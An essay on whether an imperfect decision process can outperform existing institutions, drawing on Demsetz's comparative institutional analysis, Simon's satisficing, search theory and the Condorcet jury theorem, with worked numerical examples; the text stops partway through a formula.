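# Must a decision process be optimal to outperform existing institutions?

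## What it means to outperform an institution

Societies hand their recurring decisions to institutions. Courts decide who waits for trial in jail, agencies decide which medicines doctors may prescribe, committees decide which research gets money, and markets determine how much firms produce. All of these institutions make mistakes, and reformers have proposed scoring formulas, lotteries, new voting rules and betting markets to replace or aid most of them. A critic can nearly always show that a proposal falls short of the best conceivable way to decide, but whether that counts against it depends on what one compares it with.

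Call the institution's existing way of making a given kind of decision, with its actual error rate and costs, the **incumbent**. Call the process that a reformer proposes as a replacement or an aid the **candidate**. If V is expected value on some agreed measure, the candidate outperforms the incumbent when V(candidate) > V(incumbent), and the best possible process appears nowhere in that inequality. One can bring it in by way of **regret**, the value lost by using a process instead of the best one available. But the incumbent's regret minus the candidate's regret is

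(V(optimal) − V(incumbent)) − (V(optimal) − V(candidate)) = V(candidate) − V(incumbent),

and the optimum cancels. Only where the incumbent is already optimal must a candidate be optimal too, and then the most it can do is tie.

A decision process does not have to be optimal to outperform an existing institution. Knowing this is not enough to determine whether a particular process does so, and three questions remain. Under what conditions is an imperfect process reliably better, rather than lucky in a few cases? Can anyone know that it is better without first working out the optimum? Does the advantage last after adoption, once the people with a stake in the decisions have learned how the new process works?

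### Three meanings of "optimal"

People who argue about optimality often mean different things by it. Suppose an agency must decide whether to approve a drug that has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Approval has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and refusal has a value of zero.

An agency that always took the option that turned out best would approve only the good drugs and average 8. An agency that has to decide before the harm appears cannot achieve this optimality of outcome. It can still make the choice that is optimal given the information it has, which is to approve, for an average of 4. That choice remains optimal by that standard even if the drug then injures people.

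Suppose the agency could also run a further trial that would show for certain whether the drug is good. If the trial costs 3 units in money and delay, the agency should run it, for a net 8 − 3 = 5. If it costs 5, the net is 3, and the agency does better to approve at once. Optimality in this third sense accounts for the resources spent on gathering information and on computing an answer from it. An agency that approves without a trial is therefore 4 units short of the best outcome and makes the best choice on its information, but whether its choice is optimal in the third sense depends on the cost of the trial.

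The third sense is the useful one for comparing institutions. An **optimal process** is the one with the highest expected value on a stated measure, given stated limits on information and computation. The limits must be explicit because a critic who loosens them without saying so can make any process look bad.

Real deciders work under **bounded information**, which means they do not know all the options or consequences, and learning more takes resources. One way to cope is **satisficing**, which means searching until an option meets a set standard, called the **aspiration level**, and then taking it. For example, an employer who hires the first applicant to pass a test is satisficing. Herbert Simon coined the word, and his model of search gave the idea an early formal statement. A society that adopts the first candidate to beat its incumbent is satisficing, with the incumbent's performance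 as the aspiration level. It may well stop searching too early, but it will still be better off than before if it has measured correctly.

### Demsetz against the ideal

In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) thought that economists too often judged institutions against standards that nothing could meet. In what he called the "nirvana approach", the analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal, finds a discrepancy and concludes that the arrangement is inefficient. He contrasted this with the "comparative institution" approach, in which the analyst compares real arrangements with each other and asks which copes best. In a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces, he lets the analyst use an ideal as a yardstick, so long as she measures every practical alternative against it and picks the one that diverges least. This is the same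 comparison as the subtraction of regrets above.

Demsetz was criticizing a 1962 paper in which Kenneth Arrow argued that free enterprise invests too little in invention and that the government, or some other body outside the profit system, would have to pay for it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter sympathetic to Demsetz, goes through the three fallacies he found in Arrow's paper.

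Harold Demsetz called one of Kenneth Arrow's errors "the grass is always greener" fallacy. He argued that Arrow had examined the market closely and the government hardly at all, and that studying the market alone cannot establish that a government agency would do better. The Fraser Institute likens this to a skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and gives the prize to the second.

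The fallacy of the free lunch is to ignore what an improvement would cost. Arrow observed that markets for some risk-shifting contracts did not exist, and he called the result non-optimal. Demsetz argued that if running such markets costs more than the relief from risk is worth, their absence would not be a defect, just as nobody calls iron mining inefficient for leaving behind ore that is too expensive to dig up.

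The third is "the people could be different". Insurance is incomplete partly because insured people take less care, which economists call moral hazard. It would be more complete if they stayed careful, but institutions have to work with people as they are. Demsetz added that the same kind of people staff the alternative. Civil servants also dislike risk, and politicians hold back improvements to the postal service because they fear that layoffs would lose them votes.

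The first and third points seem to me-proof against most objections; the second needs more care.

Demsetz only supposed that the missing markets would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute treats this as a finding and calls their absence a market success. Unless someone measures the cost, the argument can defend any existing arrangement, and the analyst has only moved the unexamined assumption from the proposed alternative to the existing institution. The same chapter cites the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange in 1973, four years after Demsetz wrote, as support for his case. But the opening also suggests that the absence of an arrangement is weak evidence that nobody could make it profitable.

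Cole argues in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz broke his own rule in his 1967 article on the origins of property rights. Demsetz imagined a tribe that hunts on common land and can change its rules only by unanimous consent. He worked out how costly it would be for the tribe to agree on limits to hunting and concluded that private ownership was preferable, but he did not estimate the cost of moving from common land to private ownership. Cole does not claim that this conclusion was wrong, only that Demsetz could not support it by counting the costs of one option. The Fraser Institute holds that Demsetz did follow his rule, and cites his remarks on risk-averse officials. The two judgments concern different papers, so both can be right.

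### Komesar's method

In 1964, Ronald Coase wrote of choosing between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures". The legal scholar Neil Komesar turned this idea into a method in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1997), which argues that choosing the right social goal settles very little until one has also chosen whether the market, the political process or the courts should pursue it.

Komesar compares institutions by asking who will take part in each, and how much money and effort that will take. People with a great deal at stake learn the facts, organise and sue, while people who each have only a little at stake mostly do not, however many they are. This skews the results even where officials are honest. *Understanding Global Governance* (Komesar, Maduro and colleagues, 2014) describes a public-spirited regulator who lacks full knowledge and has to rely on others for information.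 Well-organised groups supply most of it, so the regulator gives their interests too much weight. Replacing politicians with experts does not by itself remove the problem.

Komesar observes that institutions tend to fail together. For example, the scattered consumers who do not lobby do not litigate either. An incumbent institution's poor record is therefore partly evidence that the problem is hard, and a candidate to replace it will face the same problem.

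Cole gives an example from land law. Richard Epstein, another legal scholar, wanted courts to compensate owners far more often when regulation lowers the value of their land. Komesar replied that the resulting claims would require a judiciary so large that its character would change. Most owners might be better off relying on legislatures, even though legislatures cause the problem.

Shaffer (2017), who admires the method, reports in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism* that some critics find it too narrow because it concentrates on incentives and neglects the habits and history of institutions, while others find that it admits too many variables to yield an answer. Adrian Vermeule accepts that the choice between institutions depends on facts, but doubts that courts can ever establish them. He therefore recommends that judges in all cases keep to the text of a statute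 and leave ambiguities to agencies or legislatures. Shaffer prefers to study each context. Vermeule's doubt is still serious, because comparing institutions is no more useful than holding them to an unreachable ideal if nobody can carry out the comparison.

### Better by what measure?

Saying that a decision process outperforms an institution requires naming a measure. A new court procedure may be cheaper and less accurate, or more accurate on average and harsher on one group. If the new process is better on some measures and worse on none, it clearly outperforms the institution. Otherwise, the comparison requires weights, or minimum standards on some of the measures. Often analysts can't measure what matters directly and have to use a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in such as the share of a court's judgments that survive appeal.

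Cole lists several possible measures of performance, including total social welfare net of transaction costs, the position of the worst off, and what people are able to do and be. He asks only that scholars make their choice clear. Shaffer finds that some writers who use Komesar's framework measure efficiency, while others look at participation. Shaffer belongs to the second group and thinks it presumptuous to prescribe a single goal for every policy.

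This stems from an older dispute about whether anything besides results should count. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whose position Cole summarises, hold that nothing else should. They argue that if fairness has weight apart from anyone's welfare, it will sometimes recommend a policy that leaves everybody worse off. Their reasoning can be reconstructed from two procedures with equal results, one of them fairer. If the fairer one is made slightly worse for every person, a principle that gives fairness independent weight still prefers it, provided the loss is small enough. Kaplow and Shavell do count a taste for fairness as part of a person's welfare.

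The opposing view is that a person can be entitled to a hearing, or to a say in who decides, whether or not this improves the decision. For example, a defendant correctly acquitted by a coin toss can still object to being tried that way. On this view, a body that takes over decisions from an elected parliament must justify its authority to the public, and it cannot do so by pointing to good results. Komesar and colleagues discuss a version of this worry, the "democratic deficit" of international bodies, but they value participation largely because it determines how well an institution serves any goal.

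The argument from universal loss seems stronger against valuing fairness for its own sake than against requiring consent. If everybody would be worse off under one procedure, everybody has a reason to agree to the other, so someone who requires consent can accept it too. When some people gain and others lose, those who judge by results and those who require consent still disagree about how to test a candidate. The first group will trade off a hearing against accuracy, while the second will refuse to consider a candidate that lacks consent, however accurate it is. Neither group has to require that the candidate be optimal.

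### A worked example

Suppose the incumbent institution is right in 60% of cases, the candidate process in 66% and the ideal process in 90%. The candidate's regret is 24 percentage points and the incumbent's is 30, so the candidate closes a fifth of the gap. Over 10,000 decisions, the candidate makes 600 fewer errors than the incumbent, and this number would be the same if the ideal process were right in 80% or 95% of cases.

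Whether avoiding those 600 errors is an improvement depends on which kinds of error each process makes. Suppose that in every 100 cases the incumbent wrongly refuses 20 people and wrongly accepts 20, while the candidate wrongly refuses 30 and wrongly accepts 4. The candidate makes 34 errors and the incumbent makes 40. But if a wrongful refusal does three times the harm of a wrongful acceptance, the candidate does more harm overall, with 30 × 3 + 4 = 94 units against the incumbent's 20 × 3 + 20 = 80.

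Then there is the matter of finding out. Let each process decide 100 separate test cases. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 points, more than the 6-point gain itself. In about one such test in five the candidate would do no better than the incumbent, or would do worse, although it is in truth superior. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm where no difference exists, each process needs about

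(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34)/0.06² ≈ 1,010 cases.

By the same formula, about thirty cases of each would be enough to distinguish the incumbent from the ideal, if anyone could run the ideal. Showing that an institution is far from perfect takes far fewer cases than showing that a particular alternative is better, which may be partly why the nirvana approach has lasted.

A tester needs fewer cases if both processes decide the same ones. If exactly one of the two is right in 20% of them, about 430 cases are enough. The tester must then know the right answer in every case, and past records often lack it. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid theirs. Statisticians call this the problem of **selective labels**, in which the records show outcomes only for the cases the incumbent let through.

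## Theory of search and good-enough stopping rules

Finding a candidate method and testing it both take time and money. A legislature that wants a better way of choosing judges has no complete list of methods, so it has to look for them, learn how each one works, and at some point stop looking. In simple cases, one can use the theory of search to calculate when to stop and how much a decider loses by settling early for something good enough.

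### Simon's satisficer

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a decision procedure that requires much less knowledge and calculation than economists of the 1950s commonly assumed. They assumed that people know every option, can work out the consequences of each and can rank them all on one scale. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations when facing choices of any complexity.

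Simon's example is the sale of a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, as her aspiration level and takes the first offer that meets it. This rule sorts offers only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, so it treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike. Simon answered that when offers come one at a time, she never has both to choose between. Even when she does, extra money beyond a certain point may matter so little to her that the two classes are a fair approximation of her preferences.

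Stopping at a good-enough option can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves. A player has far less to examine if he looks for a clearly won position and stops once he has a move that leads to one. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to follow fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who has refused offers near $13,000 for a month begins to think $13,000 acceptable, so she eventually sells. She could instead keep her price and widen the search, for example by advertising in another city. Simon regarded deciders who mostly widen the search as more persistent than those who mostly lower their standard. He had noticed the tendency to widen the search when he gave students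 and friends a problem that could bring them large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. Many of them disliked the options and tried to invent safer ones.

Adjustment of this kind can also go wrong when several people do it at once. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) simulated organisations in which each manager looks for a good-enough solution to one part of a shared problem. As the parts became more interdependent, the managers' aspiration levels fluctuated, sometimes falling below zero, and they searched so intensely that it might destabilise the organisation. This is probably because each manager's changes affect the results that the others use to judge their own changes. The simulation is a warning about how this problem could arise, but it provides little evidence of how often it occurs in real organisations.

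### Where to stop

Simon's seller picks her price intuitively. We can calculate how much she loses by doing so in a simple case. The options' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Inspecting each option, including the first, costs c. The searcher may stop at any time and take the best option she has seen.

Suppose the best so far is worth y. Another inspection helps only if it turns up a value x greater than y, and then it adds x − y. The average gain from one more inspection is therefore

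∫ (x − y) dx, from x = y to x = 1, which equals (1 − y)²/2.

She should go on as long as this exceeds c. The gain shrinks as y rises, and the best option so far never gets worse, so once another inspection is not worth its price it never will be again. That is why she can look one step ahead and ignore the rest. The best aspiration level r is the value at which gain and cost are equal:

(1 − r)²/2 = c, or r = 1 − √(2c).

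With c = 0.02, r = 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. One option in five is worth at least 0.8, so she inspects five on average and pays 0.10. The one she takes is worth 0.90 on average, midway between 0.8 and 1, which leaves her with 0.80.

The net payoff equals the aspiration level because, as Simon showed in the appendix to his paper, the best acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect if she refuses that day's offer and sets her prices optimally afterwards. If she has a deadline, she can work backwards from it to find these prices. Suppose she receives one offer a day, again between 0 and 1, with no cost of waiting, and must sell by the third day. On the last day she accepts any offer, for an average of 0.5. She should therefore refuse offers below 0.5 on the second day, which makes her expected payoff at that point 0.625, so on the first day she should refuse offers below 0.625. In this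 example, even the optimal seller lowers her standard as time passes.

For any aspiration level a in the version without a deadline, the average net payoff is

(1 + a)/2 − c/(1 − a).

The first term is the average value of the option she accepts, and the second is her average total inspection cost. The results for c = 0.02 follow, with a fixed sample of twenty for comparison.

| Rule | Average number inspected | Average value taken | Net payoff |
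|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first option | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Aspiration level 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Aspiration level 0.8 (optimal) | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Aspiration level 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Aspiration level 0.96 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Aspiration level 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Inspect 20 and take the best | 20 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A satisficer who aims at 0.6 loses only 0.05 compared with the optimum. She does much better than someone who takes the first option, or than a thorough searcher who inspects twenty, even though the thorough searcher usually ends up with a better option. The best fixed number to inspect is six, which yields about 0.74, slightly less than the satisficer gets, because a fixed sample makes the searcher keep paying for inspections after she has found an excellent option.

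Suppose the incumbent institution takes the first option it sees. The formula equals 0.48 at a = 0 and a = 0.96, and every aspiration level between them does better. A candidate that satisfices can therefore outperform the incumbent with a wide range of aspiration levels, although only one of them is optimal.

### Badly set aspiration levels

A searcher also has to misjudge the cost of inspections badly before she loses much. If she believes that each one costs 0.08, four times the truth, she sets an aspiration level of 0.6, and if she believes that it costs 0.005, a quarter of the truth, she sets 0.9. In both cases she nets 0.75 on average.

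Errors at the extremes are less symmetrical. If she sets the standard too low, she can lose at most 0.32, because the worst she can do is take the first option. If she sets it too high, her loss has no limit. On average, at 0.98 she loses slightly more by searching than she gains from the option she accepts, and at 0.99 her net loss is about 1 unit. Above 1 she never stops. Someone unsure where to set the standard should therefore lean towards the low side, at least when each search reduces the payoff and nothing forces them to stop.

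All this assumes that she knows the range of the options. Suppose she correctly calculates a threshold of 0.8, but the options then get worse and range only from 0 to 0.7. If she keeps her old rule, she will search forever, because no option reaches 0.8. A satisficer who aims for 0.6 now has to inspect seven options on average but still nets 0.51, close to the 0.53 that the best rule for the new conditions would yield.

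Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described this choice in general terms. A decider can simplify the problem enough to compute the optimum, or keep a more realistic picture of it and look for a satisfactory answer. Simon had taken the first approach himself, in work with three colleagues on production scheduling. A company whose orders fluctuate can keep production steady by holding stock, but computing the best schedule exactly took too much computing to be practical. They assumed that all the company's costs were quadratic. The best rule was then linear, and the company needed to know only its expected sales, not the rest of the probability distribution. The rule was optimal for a company with quadratic costs and, at best, satisfactory for a real one. Simon thought that neither approach was better in general. As the example with worsening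 options shows, how well an optimum for a simplified problem works in practice depends on how good the simplification is.

Lowering the aspiration level during the search gives some protection against setting it too high. Suppose the searcher starts at 0.8 and lowers her standard by 0.05 after each refusal. In the original conditions she nets about 0.77, which is 0.03 less than if she had kept her standard fixed. When the options range only up to 0.7, she nets about 0.44, well below the optimum of 0.53, but she stops by the seventeenth option at the latest, when her standard reaches zero.

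Courts and agencies usually have to reach a decision whatever options turn up, and holding out for a fixed standard cannot guarantee one. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, give the example of a worker who holds out for a certain wage and would never take a job if every offer were lower. They prove that if there are finitely many kinds of option, any rule that stops on every possible sequence must do so within some fixed number of options. An institution that promises always to reach a decision has therefore accepted a maximum length of search, even if nobody has written it down.

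### Learning over many decisions

Institutions make the same kind of decision repeatedly and can use the results of earlier decisions to improve later ones. Simon suggested in his lecture that in the long run, satisficing with an aspiration level that adapts might amount to optimal choice with search costs included. Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009), in *Satisficing*, modelled mathematically what satisficing leads to over time, both for one decider and for several who affect each other. They found that it can produce optimal behaviour in the long run in one class of problems, and that it produces "sensible but not optimal" behaviour in all the others.

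A case much simpler than their model shows how such a division can arise. An agency repeatedly chooses between two contractors. It keeps the current one if the latest job met its standard and switches if it did not. If one contractor always meets the standard and the other sometimes fails, the agency eventually settles on the reliable one for good. Its behaviour from then on is optimal without any calculation, provided no better contractor exists.

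But suppose that the better contractor succeeds on 80% of jobs and the worse on 50%. The agency, which switches after every failure, now leaves the better contractor after 20% of jobs and the worse after 50%, so in the long run it gives the better one 5/7 of the work. About 71% of all jobs succeed, compared with 65% if the agency chose by tossing a coin and 80% if it always used the better contractor. The agency overreacts to single failures, which even the better contractor will sometimes have. If it switched only after two failures in a row, the better contractor would get 5/6 of the work and 75% of jobs would succeed.

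If the standard is too low and both contractors always meet it, the agency stays with whichever it happened to try first, unless its aspiration level rises. So whether satisficing ends at the optimum depends on whether some option reliably meets the standard and whether the standard is high enough to exclude the rest.

Always pursuing the optimum has a drawback too, because it takes a great deal of evidence to tell the best option from a close rival. By the formula used earlier for test cases, telling a process that is right 66% of the time from one that is right 65% of the time takes about 35,000 cases of each, against about 1,010 when the rival is right 60% of the time. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* addresses this problem for "bandits", which are repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs. Standard learning algorithms are designed to converge on the best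 option, and they can do poorly when finding it takes far more information than finding one nearly as good. The paper proposes an algorithm designed to seek a nearly optimal option from the start. The gain depends on how much the decider values early results over late ones, and an agency that will use a procedure for fifty years has more reason to keep testing than one that will use it for two.

### Goals that have no common scale

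The calculations so far have put every option on one scale. In the 1930s, Simon studied a case where this was impossible, the public playgrounds of Milwaukee. As he recalls in his lecture, the two agencies that jointly ran them could not agree on how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervisors. The textbook rule in economics was to spend on each until the last dollar did equal good in both, but the agencies had no measure of that good. The head of public works saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the head of recreation saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

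In such cases, his 1955 paper sets a separate aspiration level for each goal, and an option is satisfactory if it meets all of them. The same rule covers one person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige, and a group whose members want different things. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, point out that someone using the rule to choose a house never has to put a price on extra floor space.

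The economist Reinhard Selten developed this into aspiration adaptation theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* outlines. The decider in his model has several goals that she cannot combine into one ranking. One option still dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. She sets an aspiration level for each goal and raises or lowers it as she learns what is feasible.

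Suppose a court takes nine months to decide a case, spends $4,000 on it and sees 12% of its judgments reversed. Reformers use these three figures as aspiration levels and examine proposals in turn. The first would take seven months with 11% reversed but cost $4,500, so they reject it. The second would take eight months and cost $3,900 with 12% reversed, so it passes. If they stop there, they have improved on the existing court without having to agree on the dollar value of a month's delay. If they follow Selten and tighten the limit on delay to seven months, they may find a third proposal that takes six months and costs $3,500 with 10% reversed, which is better than the second on all three measures.

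The method's weakness is that separate standards don't allow trade-offs between goals. Many people would gladly pay $500 more per case for the rejected proposal's two months less delay and fewer reversals. If no proposal meets all three standards, the reformers must also decide which one to lower. They then have to judge how much each goal matters, but only for the goals and amounts in conflict.

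### Is satisficing only optimisation with the costs counted?

In 1961 the economist George Stigler treated search as a purchase of information. A person buying a used car should visit another dealer as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost of the visit. If that is the whole theory of search, the formula for r is all one needs, and a seller who aims at 0.6 either faces higher costs than we thought or has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists still commonly treat limited rationality as optimisation under constraints. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut 2007) rejects a "hallway syllogism" that circulates among them, which says that bounded rationality is just satisficing, satisficing is just search with the cost of computation included, and therefore bounded rationality is a small change to the theory of optimal search.

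A version of the optimisers' view has mathematical support. *Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2014) showed that earning rewards above a threshold is equivalent to a standard bandit problem in which one maximises. If an option scores 1 when it clears the threshold and 0 when it does not, the best satisficer is the one with the highest average score. One can therefore satisfice optimally, but somebody who merely satisfices has not necessarily done so.

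In the 1990s, the artificial intelligence researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave the optimisers' position a more careful form, called bounded optimality. They apply the standard of optimality to programs rather than to individual choices. A program is bounded optimal for a given machine and class of environments if no other program that can run on that machine would achieve a higher expected value in those environments. Such a program may make many poor choices, as long as any program that avoided them would lose more elsewhere, for instance by being too slow. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply similar reasoning to people in resource-rational analysis. They look for the mental strategy with the highest expected value after a deduction for the time and thought it uses.

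Critics reply that working out the best amount of thinking itself takes thought. The house seller who wants to spend the right amount of effort on her acceptance price must estimate how much further effort would improve it, then decide how much effort to put into that estimate, and so on without end. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, raised a similar worry in the 1960s. If a person bets on a remote digit of π, the theory requires him to calculate the digit, even when the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that this would lead to paradox. Gerd Gigerenzer, as Wall reports, adds that Stigler's rule may need more knowledge and calculation than the perfect rationality it was supposed to replace. The arithmetic of search supports this, because deriving an aspiration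 level of 0.8 requires knowing the cost of search and the probability of every value, even though applying it only requires looking at the option at hand.

Milton Friedman's way around this difficulty is to let economists describe people *as if* they solved the problem, provided the predictions are accurate. That may be enough for predicting the price of used cars, but it doesn't help a reformer write a procedure for officials, who must be able to carry out its steps.

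Bounded optimality is a better reply, because the agent that runs a program does not have to be the one that chose it. A designer can do the optimising beforehand, or evolution and long practice can do some of it, and the agent then follows the result. This stops the regress for the agent, but the designer still needs a description of the environments the program will meet. She also has to decide when to stop looking for a better program, and if she stops at one that seems good enough, she has satisficed.

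Simon accepts in his reply that rationality can be judged at more than one level. A person can choose sensibly within a given aspiration level, and can also adjust that level by some sensible procedure. To judge which of two procedures is more rational, one needs a wider standard that covers both, and should say at which level the comparison is being made. There is no obligation to go on to higher levels. I find this convincing for comparing institutions, since one can measure how well two procedures did and what resources they used without knowing the best way to choose a procedure.

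Whether going up a level is worthwhile depends a good deal on how often one will use the answer. In the example above, raising the aspiration level from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth 0.05, the cost of two and a half inspections. Someone selling one house should not spend more than that on learning the distribution of offers. For an agency making 10,000 such choices, the same improvement is worth 500, the cost of 25,000 inspections, so a serious study may be well worth its cost. The regress is therefore a weaker reason for an institution to skip such a study than for an individual.

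Artinger and colleagues think that much of the quarrel comes from mixing up two kinds of situation. Under *risk*, the decider knows every option, every possible consequence and all the probabilities, so they can calculate an optimum, and a satisficer will usually do worse. Under *uncertainty*, nobody can list everything that might happen. Savage gave planning a picnic as an example of a case to which his own theory did not apply. In problems like chess, the rules are clear but no computer could work through all the possible games. Artinger and colleagues argue that a satisficing rule can outperform more complex methods both under uncertainty and in problems like chess, much as simple formulas sometimes predict better than complicated ones.

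An optimiser can answer that if a simple rule does best once we count everything, then that rule is the optimum. The two sides then disagree mostly about words, but they still dispute whether anybody can calculate the optimum in advance. The critics seem right that nobody can for most decisions that institutions face. A legislature reforming its courts does not know the distribution of possible reforms, whereas the searcher in the example knows that values run evenly from 0 to 1. The optimisers are still right that searching takes time and resources, and that a standard chosen without regard to this can be badly wrong.

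### Taking less than the best when the best is free

Every defence of satisficing so far has relied on the time, effort or money needed to find, compute or test something better. The philosopher Michael Slote made the more radical claim that knowingly taking the lesser good need not be irrational even without such obstacles. He imagined someone who has had a good lunch and is offered a snack in the afternoon. She would enjoy it, and it would cost her nothing and do her no harm, but she turns it down because she is fine as she is.

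Many readers find this example persuasive, but perhaps largely because it concerns a person's own pleasure. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka argues that a formal principle can be plausible for one kind of value and not for another. He finds it attractive to be content with a sufficient absolute level of subjective values, such as a person's own happiness. By the same reasoning, Slote's case does not simply carry over to public decisions. A woman may decline a pleasure that only she would have had, but a transplant committee that could save another patient without any sacrifice, and declined because it had already saved enough, would be giving up something that belonged to somebody else.

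In his reply to Slote in the symposium *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote, 1984), Philip Pettit accepted that people who judge actions by their results can have good, if inconclusive, reasons to prefer a *policy* of satisficing. Without some such reason, he held, the policy is irrational for anyone. One reason might be that always looking for the best can make a person anxious and slow. A habit of stopping at good enough might then serve her better over a lifetime, even if she occasionally misses an improvement that would have had no drawback in that single choice.

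In another special case, there is no best option. If someone may choose any number of happy days, there is always a larger number, so she cannot follow an instruction to choose the best. She has to pick some number that is large enough. Taking less than one could have had is therefore sometimes unavoidable, but this does not help Slote in cases where a best option exists and is within reach.

Later critics rejected satisficing as a theory of moral duty. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulated several versions and argued that each allows people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose saving five people counts as enough, and eight will be saved if nobody interferes. A rule that requires only a good enough outcome would permit a bystander to intervene so that only six are saved. Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to repair the theory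 by tying the standard to effort. In his version, people need not exert themselves beyond a certain limit, but they must do at least as much good as they can with the effort they make, so they may not throw away a benefit for nothing. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, rejects this version too.

Chappell's condition is nevertheless a reasonable demand on an institution. If a hospital has two scoring rules ready to use, equal in price and equally acceptable to patients, and knows that one saves more lives, the effort of searching gives it no reason to use the other. The worse rule might still outperform the hospital's current process.

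## Theorems that compare a non-optimal rule with a baseline

Unlike the searcher in the earlier examples, reformers seldom know enough about their options to calculate the best rule. But in a few areas, mathematicians have proved that a simple rule beats a particular baseline without having to work out the best rule. The clearest results concern majority votes, auctions and piecemeal changes to an existing policy. Each result depends on easily stated assumptions that are often false.

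### Majority votes

Suppose an agency relies on an expert who gets 65% of its yes-or-no cases right. It could replace him with five people who each get only 60% right, and take a vote. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies if the voters judge independently and all have the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. The accuracy of the majority then rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. With five voters, the probability that at least three are right is

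10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683,

so the majority beats the expert by 3.3 percentage points. Three such voters would be right 64.8% of the time and narrowly lose to him, while 25 would be right about 85% of the time.

Adding two voters to a group of three changes the result only if the vote was 2–1 and both new voters side with the minority. This corrects a wrong decision in 10.4% of cases and overturns a right one in 6.9%, so accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points. The two probabilities have the same factors, except that the first has an extra p where the second has an extra 1 − p. Adding two voters therefore improves accuracy at every group size as long as p exceeds one half.

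The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer whatever the group decides, such as whether a defendant committed the crime.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that giving everyone one vote is the best way to combine opinions if the voters are equally able and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the voters differ in ability, the best weight for each vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right, because the odds from independent votes multiply and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Suppose one member of a group of five is right 80% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time. That member should have about 3.4 times the weight of each colleague, so only all four together can overrule her. The weighted vote is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the equal vote.

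The equal vote still easily beats the agency's 65% expert. But if the agency already relies only on the 80% member, replacing her with an equal-vote committee makes its decisions worse, even if she sits on the committee. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that the majority is more accurate than the average voter under many mixtures of ability, but an institution that relies on its best judge has a higher baseline than that average.

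*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that for large groups of independent voters, inexact weights that correlate with competence can be enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold.

### Shared errors

Independence is the assumption that most often fails. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it does not make their errors independent. Scientists learn the same methods, and jurors hear the same witnesses, so if a witness lies convincingly, most of the jury will be wrong together.

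Five voters may each still be right 60% of the time overall, but with accuracy that depends on the evidence. In half of all cases the evidence is clear, and each voter is right 90% of the time. In the other half it is misleading, and each is right 30% of the time. The majority is right in 99.1% of the clear cases and 16.3% of the misleading ones, or 57.7% overall. That is worse than both the expert and a single voter. Adding more voters lowers the figure towards 50%, because a large group is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

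In this example, the correlation between any two voters' success is 0.375. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much such a correlation reduces a group's effective size. The vote share of n voters with correlation γ varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. The five voters here therefore have an effective size of two, and a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 have an effective size of about ten.

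However, correlation alone does not determine accuracy. Suppose that in 37.5% of cases all five voters follow one source that is right 60% of the time, and in the rest they judge independently. The correlation is again 0.375, but the majority is right 65.2% of the time, still slightly more often than the expert. A reformer therefore needs to know how often most of the group will be wrong, which an average correlation does not show.

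Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in committees of language models, which can vote on thousands of cases with known answers. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking whether a program works. They assumed that each voter's judgment combines a shared component and a private one. If ρ is the correlation between these underlying judgments, the error rate of a majority of unlimited size is

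Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

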